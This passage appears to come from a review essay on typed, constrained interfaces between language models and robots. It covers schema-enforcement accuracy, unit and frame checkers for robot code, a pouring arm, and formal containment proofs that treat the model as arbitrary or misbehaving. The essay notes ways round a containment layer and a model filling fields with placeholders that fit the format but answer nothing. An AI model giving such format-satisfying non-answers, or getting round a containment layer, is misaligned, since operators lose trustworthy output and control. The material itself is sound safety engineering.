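The formula also suggests that a more informative type should help more, because it makes $Z_t$ smaller without excluding the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking models to join the last letters of four names. Requiring exactly four letters helped more consistently than enforcing the JSON format alone. The gains reached 17.4% across this task and an eight-name version.

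### Valid outputs with the wrong content

Small models suit robots because they can run on board, but they are also the most likely to fill a valid format with the wrong content. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. Forcing outputs to match a schema raised the share that were valid from 61.5% to 100%. The share that were both valid and correct went from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate because it had often failed to produce valid JSON when only prompted to.

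Ray also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on calls that create calendar events. All 200 outputs were valid both with and without the hard schema, but the schema reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid call with the right person, date and time, but a duration of 180 minutes.

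This drop is hard to reconcile with the proof, because a mask that removes only invalid tokens should hardly affect a model whose free outputs are all valid. The cause must therefore be elsewhere in the set-up, perhaps in an engine that accepts only one field order or spacing style when the schema permits several. Ray treats the result as a property of the whole serving system, and found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different engine enforced the same schema. A robotics team should therefore compare how many commands are correct, as well as how many are valid, on the exact model and engine it plans to use.

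### Does a strict format impair reasoning?

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and a strict format can leave no room for those steps. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that format restrictions, especially enforced JSON, can hinder reasoning but improve classification, where the model picks one of a few labels. Sending the delivery robot to a lab that the nurse has named is close to classification, but planning how to collect samples from three wards and reach two labs before they close takes reasoning.

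Later studies disagree about whether the damage comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared asking alone with enforcing the format by masking, using mathematics, science and logic problems. Across six open models, asking alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Masking lowered it by a further 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, although it raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. However, their scoring gave credit for right answers inside broken JSON, which a robot's parser would reject, so the comparison leaves out the main benefit of masking. They also warn against applying their findings to function calling, where the format is part of what makes an answer correct.

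Verma found the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON raised or lowered accuracy by only a few points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The proof rules out a loss as large as Llama's if the grammar allowed the correct answer and the reasoning stayed the same. A plausible explanation is that the grammar also changed the reasoning, for instance by requiring an opening bracket where Llama would have begun its working.

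Some newer commercial models show little of this problem. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss, and some gains, when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano for structured output without masking. With masking, GPT-5.4-nano still did well in JSON but lost 59 points on mathematics in XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the format but gave no answer.

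Accuracy also fell steeply when an interface left no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 100 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 60% when it could write freely, but only 10% when it had to answer with a function call, because it put an answer straight into the arguments without reasoning first. Fan did not test token masking, so this result concerns the design of the interface. On easier problems, which the models solved at least 90% of the time, no format made a statistically significant difference.

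### Reasoning first, then the command

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the command that follows. This approach has theoretical as well as experimental support. A grammar with finitely many outputs, such as the delivery robot's, limits how many tokens the model can write and therefore how many steps of computation it can perform. According to Lee and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that without reasoning tokens, such a grammar restricts a model to problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve.

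A designer can make room for reasoning in several ways:

- **A reasoning field in the schema.** The field has to come before the command, because a model that writes from left to right cannot use reasoning it has not yet written. In one of the planning environments, Omelchenko and Strukov found that this made DeepSeek-R1:8b much more accurate.
- **Two separate calls.** The first answers in plain text, and the second converts that answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened two.
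- **A switch within one output.** The model writes freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and the mask applies from there on. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

Having a model reason first and format afterwards doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy. When Fan tried this, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini regained about 80% and 87% of the accuracy they had lost to a complex JSON format. On the four-name task, Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.4% when it reasoned inside JSON, and 68.9% when it reasoned freely and the larger Qwen3-32B then wrote the answer as JSON. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON.

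Free reasoning also brings back the delay that masking removed in the planning study. Asking the model to be brief does not reliably limit this delay. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to reason in 256 tokens, it used 433 on average. The decoding software can limit the delay by stopping the reasoning at a fixed length and starting the constrained command there. The robot must then read only the constrained part as a command, since the reasoning may include commands the model considered and rejected, such as `go(pharmacy, 1.5)`.

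## What can a type say about a physical quantity, an object or a place?

Schemas allow errors such as the 180-minute meeting because "number" is a loose type. A narrower type can record what a number measures, where it is measured from, or which real object a name refers to.

The command `go(place, speed)` can send the delivery robot only to named places. Suppose the hospital adds `go_to(x, y, speed)` so that the robot can stop beside a trolley in a corridor. Here `x` and `y` are the distances in metres east and north of the building's south-west corner, and the building is 120 metres by 80. The robot is at (40, 25), facing north, and a nurse asks it to come up to a trolley two metres ahead. The right command is `go_to(40, 27, 0.6)`.

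If all three fields have the bare type `number`, `go_to(-5000, 27, 900)` is well-formed. An engineer can add meaning to the fields in several ways:

| What the type adds | An error it catches | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Range: `x` from 0 to 120, `y` from 0 to 80 | `x` = 4000, from a program that works in centimetres | `x` and `y` swapped, giving (27, 40) |
| Named choice: speed is `slow`, `normal` or `fast` | `as_fast_as_possible` | `fast` in a crowded corridor |
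| Unit: speed in metres per second | 2.16 km/h (a slow 0.6 m/s) read as 2.16 m/s | the distance to the trolley in the field for `x`, since both are in metres |
| Frame: coordinates measured from the map's corner | (2, 0), the trolley's position as measured from the robot | map coordinates computed while the robot's estimate of its own position was three metres out |
| Reference: an object the robot detects now | `trolley_7`, which a porter has taken away | `trolley_2` when the nurse meant `trolley_1` |
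| State: no driving while the cabinet is open | setting off with the cabinet open | setting off with the cabinet closed and empty |

A grammar can enforce a range digit by digit. With one decimal place for each coordinate and the original ten speeds, the ranges allow 1,201 × 801 × 10 commands, or about 9.6 million. But separate ranges for `x` and `y` always describe a rectangle, and many points in the hospital's rectangle lie inside walls. A validator has to check both coordinates together against the map to exclude those points.

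Named choices prevent the LLM from making unit errors. If the hospital's engineers define `slow` as 0.6 m/s, the LLM can't confuse metres per second with kilometres per hour, because it never writes a number.

Unit and frame labels give weaker protection when the model writes them itself. If the LLM outputs `2.16 m/s`, the decoder can confirm that `m/s` is a permitted unit, but it cannot detect that the figure began as kilometres per hour. Labels are more trustworthy in the conventional software below the interface, where an analysis tool can trace a number back to the sensor or map that produced it. That software also needs checking, since it can turn a correct command into a wrong movement.

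### Checking units in code that never mentions them

A unit type stores an exponent for each base unit. Speed has exponent 1 for metres and −1 for seconds. If $[a]$ is the list of exponents for the quantity $a$, then

$$[a \times b] = [a] + [b], \qquad a + b \text{ is valid only if } [a] = [b]$$

Comparison and assignment also require equal exponents. Some programming interfaces let the programmer declare these types. Ozobot's *Units* documents one in which a distance has the type `Value[DistanceDomain]` and the framework rejects a speed in metres per second where it expects a percentage.

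Most robot code does not declare physical units. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) examined 213 open-source projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting the programs that run a robot. Only three used boost::units, a C++ library for declaring units, so the researchers built Phriky-Units, a tool that infers units from unmodified code.

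The tool relies on ROS messages, the standard data structures in which programs exchange measurements and commands. Their documentation gives units; for example, `position.x` is in metres. Ore and colleagues spent three to four days listing the units of 246 such fields by hand. When a program copies one of these fields into a variable, the tool gives the variable the same unit. It then applies the rules above to each expression, working from the inside out.

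The following line of C++ comes from the published software and dataset for Phys, a later tool:

```
err_d = sqrt(err_x * err_x + err_y + err_y);
```

The programmer wanted the straight-line distance $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ but typed a plus sign where the second multiplication should be. C++ accepts the line because every variable is an ordinary number. If `err_x` and `err_y` come from position fields, `err_x * err_x` is in square metres and `err_y` is in metres, so a unit checker reports the addition as an error. For position errors of 3 and 4 metres, the line gives 4.1 metres instead of 5. It gives the right answer when `err_y` is 2, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so a test using that value would pass.

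Constants and privately defined variables often have no known unit. If a value is multiplied by one of these unknowns, Phriky-Units treats the unit of the product as unknown too, and marks any report that depends on it as low-confidence. In 934,124 lines of code, 40 of the tool's 46 high-confidence reports were genuine inconsistencies, as were 64 of its 171 low-confidence reports. The rest were false alarms. Nobody had a complete list of the unit errors in this code, so the share that the tool missed is unknown.

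Not all of the "genuine" inconsistencies were harmful. In 33 of the 40 high-confidence cases, one variable had held two different units, which can happen harmlessly when a programmer reuses a temporary variable. Five of the others were additions of mismatched units and two were comparisons. Ore and colleagues showed eight examples to ten people in robotics laboratories, who judged the inconsistency a problem in 56% of their answers and possibly a problem in another 34%.

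Later tools inferred units for more variables. Phriky-Units could assign units to only a small fraction of the variables that needed them, so Phys, by Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), added hints such as variable names. *SA4U* (2022) used records of simulated runs and the definitions of communication protocols to infer units in drone firmware. It found 14 previously undetected bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two popular open-source autopilots. It can also distinguish millimetres from metres, which exponents alone cannot do because both measure length.

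More inference doesn't settle whether a mismatch is a mistake. In 2024, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?*, studied 180 mismatches that Phys had reported in 115 files and found that programmers had made many of them on purpose. One common case involves robots that steer by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds. If the robot's forward speed is $v$, its turning rate is $\omega$ and its wheels are a distance $b$ apart, the wheel speeds should be

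$$v_{\text{left}} = v - \frac{\omega b}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{right}} = v + \frac{\omega b}{2}$$

Many programs compute wheel speeds as $v - \omega$ and $v + \omega$, which mixes metres per second with radians per second. If the delivery robot's wheels are half a metre apart and it drives at 1.5 m/s while turning at 0.4 radians per second, the correct wheel speeds are 1.4 and 1.6 m/s. The shortcut gives 1.1 and 1.9 m/s, which would turn the robot at four times the intended rate. The shortcut is harmless only if other code rescales the turning command. Canelas and colleagues regard it as standard practice that checkers should ignore, but a checker that ignored it would also miss the cases where the rescaling code is absent.

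Controllers produce similar reports. The proportional term multiplies an error by a constant. If the error is an angle and the result is a turning rate, the constant must have units of "per second", but programmers usually write it as a bare number.

### Where coordinates are measured from

A frame of reference is an origin and a set of axes from which software measures positions. The delivery robot's camera software places the trolley at (2, 0), two metres forward and none to the left. To get map coordinates, the software must rotate this by the robot's heading, here 90 degrees, and add the robot's position:

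$$\begin{pmatrix}40\\27\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}40\\25\end{pmatrix}$$

If the program skips this step and issues `go_to(2, 0, 0.6)`, the robot sets off for the corner of the building, 45 metres away, even though both coordinates are in metres and within range.

*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) reports that even a simple commercial robot can have 81 coordinate frames. ROS arranges frames in a tree, so a programmer with 13 frames defines 12 transforms and the software works out all 156 conversions between pairs. Axis conventions also differ between frames. ROS normally uses forward, left and up for a robot's body, but right, down and forward for a camera's optical frame. A point one metre ahead is (1, 0, 0) in the first convention and (0, 0, 1) in the second. A program that reads the camera's coordinates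 as body coordinates will place that point one metre above the robot.

PhysFrame infers frames much as Phriky-Units infers units. It collects frame names from the code and start-up files, then follows each value through assignments and conversions. It works out changes of axes from constants in the program. For example, a rotation matrix relabels the axes if it contains only 0, 1 and −1, with one non-zero entry in each row and column. If a program multiplies several such matrices, the tool computes their combined effect. It reports an error if the resulting axes don't match the convention for the frame named in the code.

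PhysFrame caught a bug in code connecting ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from camera images while tracking the camera's position. The code had to convert from ROS axes to ORB-SLAM2 axes, apply the camera's measured rotation, and convert back, but it omitted the last conversion. PhysFrame had no value for the camera's rotation, which varies as the robot moves, but it could combine the fixed matrices around it. Those matrices turned forward-left-up axes into right-down-forward axes, but the code published the result as a transform between two frames that both use forward-left-up.

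Kate and colleagues ran PhysFrame on 180 ROS projects. Of its 190 reports, 154 were genuine and 36 were false alarms. They sent 52 of the genuine ones to developers and received 18 replies. Developers acknowledged or fixed the problem in 15 of those cases.

The overall figure combines very different categories of report. Of the genuine reports, 92 were for missing frame names and 29 were for transforms whose variable names had the two frames reversed. These errors can mislead the next programmer without affecting how the robot moves today. Incorrect transforms, the category that includes the ORB-SLAM2 bug, produced 17 reports, nine of them false alarms. The tool cannot distinguish a change of axis convention from a sensor mounted at a right angle. Kate and colleagues expect that a sound checker will need programmers to declare frames explicitly.

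### What ordinary robot messages leave open

ROS message types catch some errors. A program can't put a word in a field for a floating-point number, or send a camera image to a program that takes a velocity. But the unit of each number appears only in the documentation. Many messages carry a `frame_id`, which names the coordinate frame in which the numbers are measured, but its type is string. ROS raises an error if the string is empty when a program tries to convert the data to another frame, but if a programmer has labelled camera coordinates `map`, ROS converts them as though they were map coordinates.

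Canelas and colleagues give several examples of correctly typed messages with the wrong content. One program filled `angular.z`, the field for turning rate, with the change in angle since the last measurement. If the robot takes ten measurements a second, the published value is a tenth of the true rate, and a controller that relies on it could turn the robot much too sharply. Other programs stored a difference in position in a velocity message, or put an angle in the unused height field of a robot that stays on the floor. Such messages work as long as every program that reads them follows the same private convention, which tools that analyse one file at a time can't confirm.

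Running the software can reveal frame errors that a type checker misses. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) makes 143 kinds of small edits to working navigation software, including incorrect coordinate changes. Every edited program still compiles. One test shifts and rotates the entire simulated world and requires the robot to follow the same path relative to it. Code that confuses positions measured from the robot with positions on the map will usually fail, because only the map positions change. The test can't detect a robot that drives at half its intended speed, because it does so in both the original world and the moved one.

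Some of the faults are values that any unit or frame type would accept. Dan reduced a steering constant from 2.0 to 0.2, which made the robot turn sluggishly and fail six of 21 simulated missions. To exclude 0.2, someone would have to know and state a minimum for that constant. Current coding agents also struggle when nobody has written such values down. Claude Opus 5.5 produced repairs that passed all the tests on 98 of 100 tasks. In 50 tasks with two faults each, 49 repairs passed but only 17 removed both faults. Of the 32 remaining faults, 18 were constants whose correct values were not in the documentation.

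### A typed interface for a pouring arm

References to objects and limits on commands in certain states need up-to-date information from the robot. Hong and colleagues at Imperial College London used both in a robot arm that pours. A depth camera and a detection program find the cups and other containers, and the software gives each one an identifier and places it in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives each object's identifier and kind, but not the image.

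The type of the pouring command is

$$\text{pour}: \left(id_{\text{tgt}} \in S_{\text{scene}},\; \theta_{\text{tilt}} \in [0, \theta_{\max}],\; \tau_{\text{duration}} \in \mathbb{R}^+\right)$$

where $S_{\text{scene}}$ is the set of identifiers in the scene model. The other two fields are the angle to which the arm tilts the container and the duration of the pour. A program checks each call in three steps. It confirms that all the fields are present with the right basic types, that the angle and duration are within set limits, and that the target is in $S_{\text{scene}}$. If the camera has found `cup_A` and `cup_B`, a call naming `cup_C` fails the third check. A call naming `cup_A` passes, even if the user meant `cup_B`. The formula also admits the cup already in the gripper as a target, so a separate precondition has to exclude it.

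The commands available to the model depend on whether the request is clear. If a user asks for coffee in "the cup" and there are two cups, the model can inspect the scene or ask which one the user means, but it can't call any command that moves the arm. If the answer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the task stops. This prevents the model from acting on a request it recognizes as ambiguous, but not on an ambiguous request it mistakes for a clear one.

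Once the request is clear, the system follows a fixed sequence of pick, move, pour and place. Each call has a motion template. The pouring template tilts the container in stages, holding it still after each, and limits the angle, rotation speed and hold time. Motion-planning software fills in the positions, then replays the complete movement against the scene model before the arm starts. It rejects any movement that would hit a modelled object, go out of reach or jump between positions. The software has no model of liquids, so it can confirm that the arm can tilt the cup, but not that the water will land in the other cup.

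The collision check depends on the scene model, which represents objects as simple cylinders. Hong and colleagues calibrated the camera's orientation to within one or two degrees. A two-degree error misplaces an object one metre from the camera by about 3.5 centimetres in the model, enough for a gripper to knock over a cup. The planning software can also have faults. The arm uses a component of MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning package. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) describes a bug in MoveIt 2 that left collision geometry out of the planning scene, so a robot could pass the check and still hit an obstacle.

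Hong and colleagues ran ten physical trials of each of four pouring tasks. They compared the full system with a hand-written script and with three versions that each lacked one feature:

| Task | Full system | Script | No fixed sequence | No safe pose | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
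| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The "safe pose" is a collision-checked position to which the arm returns between risky stages. "Retry" means planning again after a failure, for instance with a different grasp. With ten trials per task, one trial changes a result by ten percentage points, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%. The means are more reliable because they are based on 40 trials each, especially the drop from 29 successes to 10 without retry.

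Retrying helped so much because many failures were temporary. The planner might fail to find a reachable grasp or enough clearance at first, then succeed with another candidate. But retrying works only for failures that the software detects. If the arm pours into the wrong cup, the checks still pass, so the software doesn't try again.

The experiment doesn't show how much the typed interface contributed. Every version with a language model kept schema validation, including the one without a fixed sequence, and the paper gives no count of the calls that validation rejected. If Claude Sonnet 4 rarely wrote an invalid call, removing validation might have changed little. To measure the effect of validation, the researchers would have to run the same system with it switched off, or at least count the rejected calls and work out what each would have made the arm do.

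Hong and colleagues also had the arm put an apple or an orange in a bowl, which required only a new schema and motion template. The arm succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the fruit was near the edge of the camera's view and the software misjudged its position. The arm collided with something while moving in to grasp the fruit, because the planner had checked the movement against an inaccurate model of the scene.

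## What can be proved about every command a model could emit?

Checking the ten permitted speeds is enough to prove that no command specifies a speed above 3.0 m/s for the delivery robot, whichever model chooses the command. An engineer might also prove that the software that carries out the commands is safe for all 1,000 of them. The strongest argument for typed interfaces is that neither proof requires any assumption about how the LLM was trained or whether someone has tampered with its prompt.

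*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turns the argument into a theorem about the containment layer, the ordinary software between a model and the outside world. Moon and Varshney checked the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework for software agents that read files and call tools. They did not test it on a robot, but the theorem doesn't depend on what the commands do, so it can apply to one.

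### A speed limit inside the wards

The hospital already forbids commands that send the robot to a ward at more than 0.9 m/s. The command `go(pharmacy, 3.0)` complies with that rule even if the robot is in a ward when it sets off, because the pharmacy isn't a ward. Suppose the hospital also wants a limit of 1.5 m/s whenever the robot is inside a ward, wherever it is going.

Let $z$ be the robot's zone, either "ward" or "elsewhere", and let $L(z)$ be the limit there, 1.5 m/s in a ward and 3.0 elsewhere. The containment layer stores a cap $c$ on the speed. One hundred times a second, it does the following:

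1. It takes the latest command, `go(p, v)`, and sends the controller the speed $x = \min(v, c)$.
2. It reads the robot's new zone $z'$ from the software that tracks its position, and sets the new cap to $c' = L(z')$.

The engineer has to prove that $x \le 1.5$ whenever $z$ is a ward. The proof shows by induction that $c = L(z)$ always holds. The robot starts in its charging bay with a cap of 3.0, so the equation holds at the start. It also holds after every step, because the layer always sets the cap to match the robot's new zone, whatever the command. The cap in a ward is therefore always 1.5, and $\min(v, 1.5)$ can't exceed 1.5. Of the 1,000 commands, 500 specify a speed above 1.5, which the layer reduces to 1.5 while the robot is in a ward.

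Attempting the proof would expose an easy mistake. Suppose a programmer updates the cap only when a new command arrives. The robot receives `go(pharmacy, 3.0)` in a corridor and still has a cap of 3.0 when its route enters a ward. The equation fails at that point, so the engineer can't complete the proof. A test would reveal the fault only if one of the test routes crossed a ward.

This proof covers only the speed that the layer requests. The wheels take time to slow down, so the engineers would have to draw each ward's boundary some distance outside its doors and prove separately that the controller brakes in time.

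### The theorem over all typed actions

Moon and Varshney describe software as a labelled transition system, $(S, A, E, s^0, \rightarrow)$. $S$ is the set of states, $s^0$ is the starting state, $A$ is the set of typed actions that the model can output, and $E$ is the set of boundary events, which the layer sends to the outside world. The relation $\rightarrow$ is the set of possible steps, in each of which an action $a$ in state $s$ produces an event $e$ and a next state $s'$. For the delivery robot, a state is a pair $(z, c)$, an action is one of the 1,000 commands, and an event is a speed $x$ sent to the controller.

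A safety policy is a predicate $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$, which is true or false of each step. The ward policy is

$$\Pi(s,a,e,s'): \quad z = \text{ward} \;\Rightarrow\; x \le 1.5$$

The theorem represents the AI by allowing any action in $A$ at every step, an assumption called havoc in program verification. In Dafny, the model is a method with no body, so the verifier must allow for every value it might return. The proof therefore covers every action sequence a real model could produce, however capable or badly behaved the model is.

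Real robot software also keeps track of its battery, its route and much else, which would clutter a proof. The theorem therefore uses two systems with the same actions, a simple abstract model $M$ and a detailed operational model $I$. One relation, $R$, pairs states of $M$ with states of $I$, and another, $Q$, pairs their events. The detailed model refines the simple one if three conditions hold:

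- (R1) The two initial states are related by $R$.
- (R2) Whenever two states are related and $I$ can take a step, $M$ can take a step with the same action that produces a related event and ends in a related state.
- (R3) For every pair of steps matched in this way, if the step of $M$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_M$, the step of $I$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_I$.

The theorem is that if $M$ satisfies $\Pi_M$ at every step under every sequence of actions, and $I$ refines $M$, then $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$ at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

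The proof starts from an arbitrary run of $I$. R1 provides a related pair of starting states. R2 matches the first step of $I$ with a step of $M$ and leaves the two systems in related states, so it also applies to the next step. Repeating this builds a run of $M$ with the same actions. $M$ is safe under every sequence of actions, so each step of this run satisfies $\Pi_M$, and R3 carries the result over to $I$.

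For the robot, $M$ could have the zone as its only state and could send any speed that exceeds neither $v$ nor $L(z)$. A state of $I$ is related to a state of $M$ if the zones agree and $c = L(z)$, and two events are related if their speeds are equal. Then $M$ could also have sent any speed $\min(v, c)$ that the layer sends. If an engineer adds battery management to the layer, $M$ stays the same, and only the matching between the two systems needs to be checked again.

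### Properties that the interface cannot express

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if someone can write it as a predicate over typed actions, events and states. Examples include speed limits, forbidden places and, if the state records where the robot has been, rules about the order in which it visits places. Truthfulness is not boundary-enforceable, because it depends on what the model's words mean.

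For the delivery robot, "deliver to the right patient" isn't boundary-enforceable either. Suppose that on two afternoons the robot is in the same state, the LLM outputs `go(ward_3, 0.9)`, the layer sends 0.9 to the controller, and the next state is the same. On the first afternoon, the patient who needs the medicine is in ward 3, but on the second she moved to ward 7 an hour earlier. Any predicate $\Pi$ has the same four inputs both times, so it must give the same result, even though one delivery is right and the other is wrong.

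The hospital could add the missing information by changing the command to `deliver(patient_id, place, speed)`, loading the list of occupied beds into the layer's state, and having the layer refuse any place that differs from the patient's recorded ward. An engineer could prove that this check works for every value of the new type. But the proof would only cover whether the place matches the record, so the medicine could still reach the wrong person if the record is out of date, if the LLM confuses two patients with the same name, or if someone has loaded the wrong box.

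Broadening the type can also weaken what a proof guarantees. Moon and Varshney warn that if an interface includes a command for running arbitrary code, the guarantee is only as good as the limits on that code. The delivery robot would have this problem if it accepted `run(program)` and the program could drive the wheels directly.

### What has to be true of the real robot

The theorem is about a model of the software, so a hospital can rely on it only if the model matches the real robot. Every physical effect has to pass through the containment layer, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. In ROS, any program on the robot's network can send speeds to the wheels unless engineers prevent it. A technician's remote-control app could therefore drive the robot through a ward at 3.0 m/s without contradicting the proof. For software agents, Moon and Varshney recommend running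 the whole system inside a sandbox that blocks other routes to the outside world. The equivalent for a robot would be to wire the motors to accept commands only from the containment layer.

The running code also has to match the operational model. Dafny can check code against the model and then translate it into Python, which avoids errors from rewriting it by hand. However, the model used for PocketFlow leaves out timing, hardware and programs that run at the same time, all of which matter in a robot. If one program sends the speed and another updates the cap, and the one updating the cap freezes, the robot will enter the ward with the cap it had in the corridor. This can't happen in the model, because every step there both sends the speed and updates the cap.

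Finally, the specification must not be vacuous. A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the ward policy checks whether the zone is called `ward`, but the map uses the names `ward_1` to `ward_30`. The condition is never true, so the proof succeeds even for a robot that passes the beds at 3.0 m/s.

Moon and Varshney found a similar fault in their own work. They used LLMs to write the specifications, and screened each one by damaging its proof in two ways and checking that Dafny then rejected it. One agent was supposed to read only approved documents, but the specification template had a list for tool calls and none for documents. An LLM that had seen the agent's code left the list of tool calls empty. The property "every tool call is approved" was then true because there were no tool calls, and no rule restricted the documents. The specification passed the screening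 and Dafny verified it. To catch such cases, Moon and Varshney propose checking that each safety property applies to something that can occur.

A specification can also be meaningful but incomplete. A layer that sends the controller a speed of zero for every command satisfies the ward policy, even though the robot never delivers anything.

The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold of the real system. For the delivery robot, it includes:

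- the safety policy, and the relations that connect the two models
- the parser that turns the LLM's text into one of the 1,000 commands
- the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the computer that runs the result
- the assumption that every physical effect is one of the modelled events
- the map, the position-tracking software, the controller, the sensors, the brakes and the wheels

The last item is specific to robots, and small changes to it can matter. The controller calculates the robot's speed from the diameter of its wheels and how fast they turn. If a technician fits wheels that are 20% larger and doesn't update the diameter setting, the robot will drive at 1.8 m/s while its software reports 1.5 m/s.

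The trusted base excludes the LLM, its training and its prompt. It also excludes constrained decoding, because the parser rejects any malformed output that a faulty decoding engine lets through.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general three-part scheme for AI systems with safety proofs. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it will not.

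In the speed-limit example, $\Pi$ is the specification and Dafny could be the verifier. The world model is almost empty, since the proof lets the robot be in any zone at the next step. Having so few assumptions makes the proof robust but limits which properties it can establish. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. "The layer never requests more than 1.5 m/s in a ward" is such a property. "The robot never knocks anyone over" concerns an outcome, so proving it requires a model of how the robot and the people around it move.

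The first argument for attempting these harder proofs is that testers can miss a fault, and conditions can change after they finish. For example, people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can check them.

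Their scheme can take account of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This bound can be weak for a robot. At 100 steps a second, an eight-hour shift has 2.88 million steps. If the chance of an error is one in a million per step, the lower bound on the chance of an error-free shift is only about 6%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an error rate of about one in three billion. The true probability is probably much higher than 6%, because errors tend to cluster. A robot that loses track of its position may be wrong for hundreds of steps in a row and then right for millions. But the hospital would need evidence of this clustering before it could claim a better figure.

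### Can anyone model a hospital corridor?

The main difficulty is modelling the environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) explains that a verifier needs models of the system and its environment as well as the property to check. For a car in rush-hour traffic, the paper says, it may be impossible even to list all the variables the environment model should include. A hospital corridor has the same problem, with visitors, drip stands, wet floors and doors that open without warning.

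A common response is over-approximation, which means using a model that allows everything the real environment could do and more. The hospital's engineers don't need to predict where a visitor will walk if they allow for every path at up to 2 m/s. Any proof that covers all those paths covers the real one, provided the visitor stays within that speed. However, some of those paths lead straight into the robot, even when it is parked, so no proof can rule out contact in this model. The engineers would have to prove a weaker property, such as "no contact while the robot is moving". Even then, a visitor one metre away could reach the robot in half a second, so it might have to stop whenever anyone came near. Seshia and colleagues warned that over-approximate models can produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

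They suggested stating the assumptions explicitly and checking them while the system runs. The delivery robot's position-tracking software could report its uncertainty, and the layer could apply the ward limit everywhere whenever that uncertainty exceeded half a metre. This would protect against position errors when the reported uncertainty was high, but not when it was low.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but nobody proved that the lander would reach the ground safely. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave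 80% of the risk. He adds that autonomous cars still have no formal guarantee against crashing, despite heavy investment, and that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in its proof. The delivery robot with the wrong wheels is an example of that last problem.

These objections challenge the larger ambition of proving that a machine will do no harm. They don't affect Moon and Varshney's theorem, which applies only to software and excludes hardware faults, among other things. But Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had overstated the larger ambition, because the scheme doesn't depend on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does accept bounds on probability as well as absolute proofs.

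Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, answered the critics at greater length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that a world model needs to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but doesn't need to be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature. She gave the example of a useful simplification in the simulation used to train a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players.

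The example also shows that such models are far from supporting a proof. A table-tennis robot can beat most people if its model is usually right, but a safety proof fails if the model is wrong even once in a dangerous direction. Ammann acknowledges that the spring model has no certified limit on its error, and suggests monitoring the robot and switching to a backup controller if reality departs from the model. She also considers the scheme less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do. Individual behaviour matters much more in a hospital corridor than in an electrical grid, which is one of the applications she favours.

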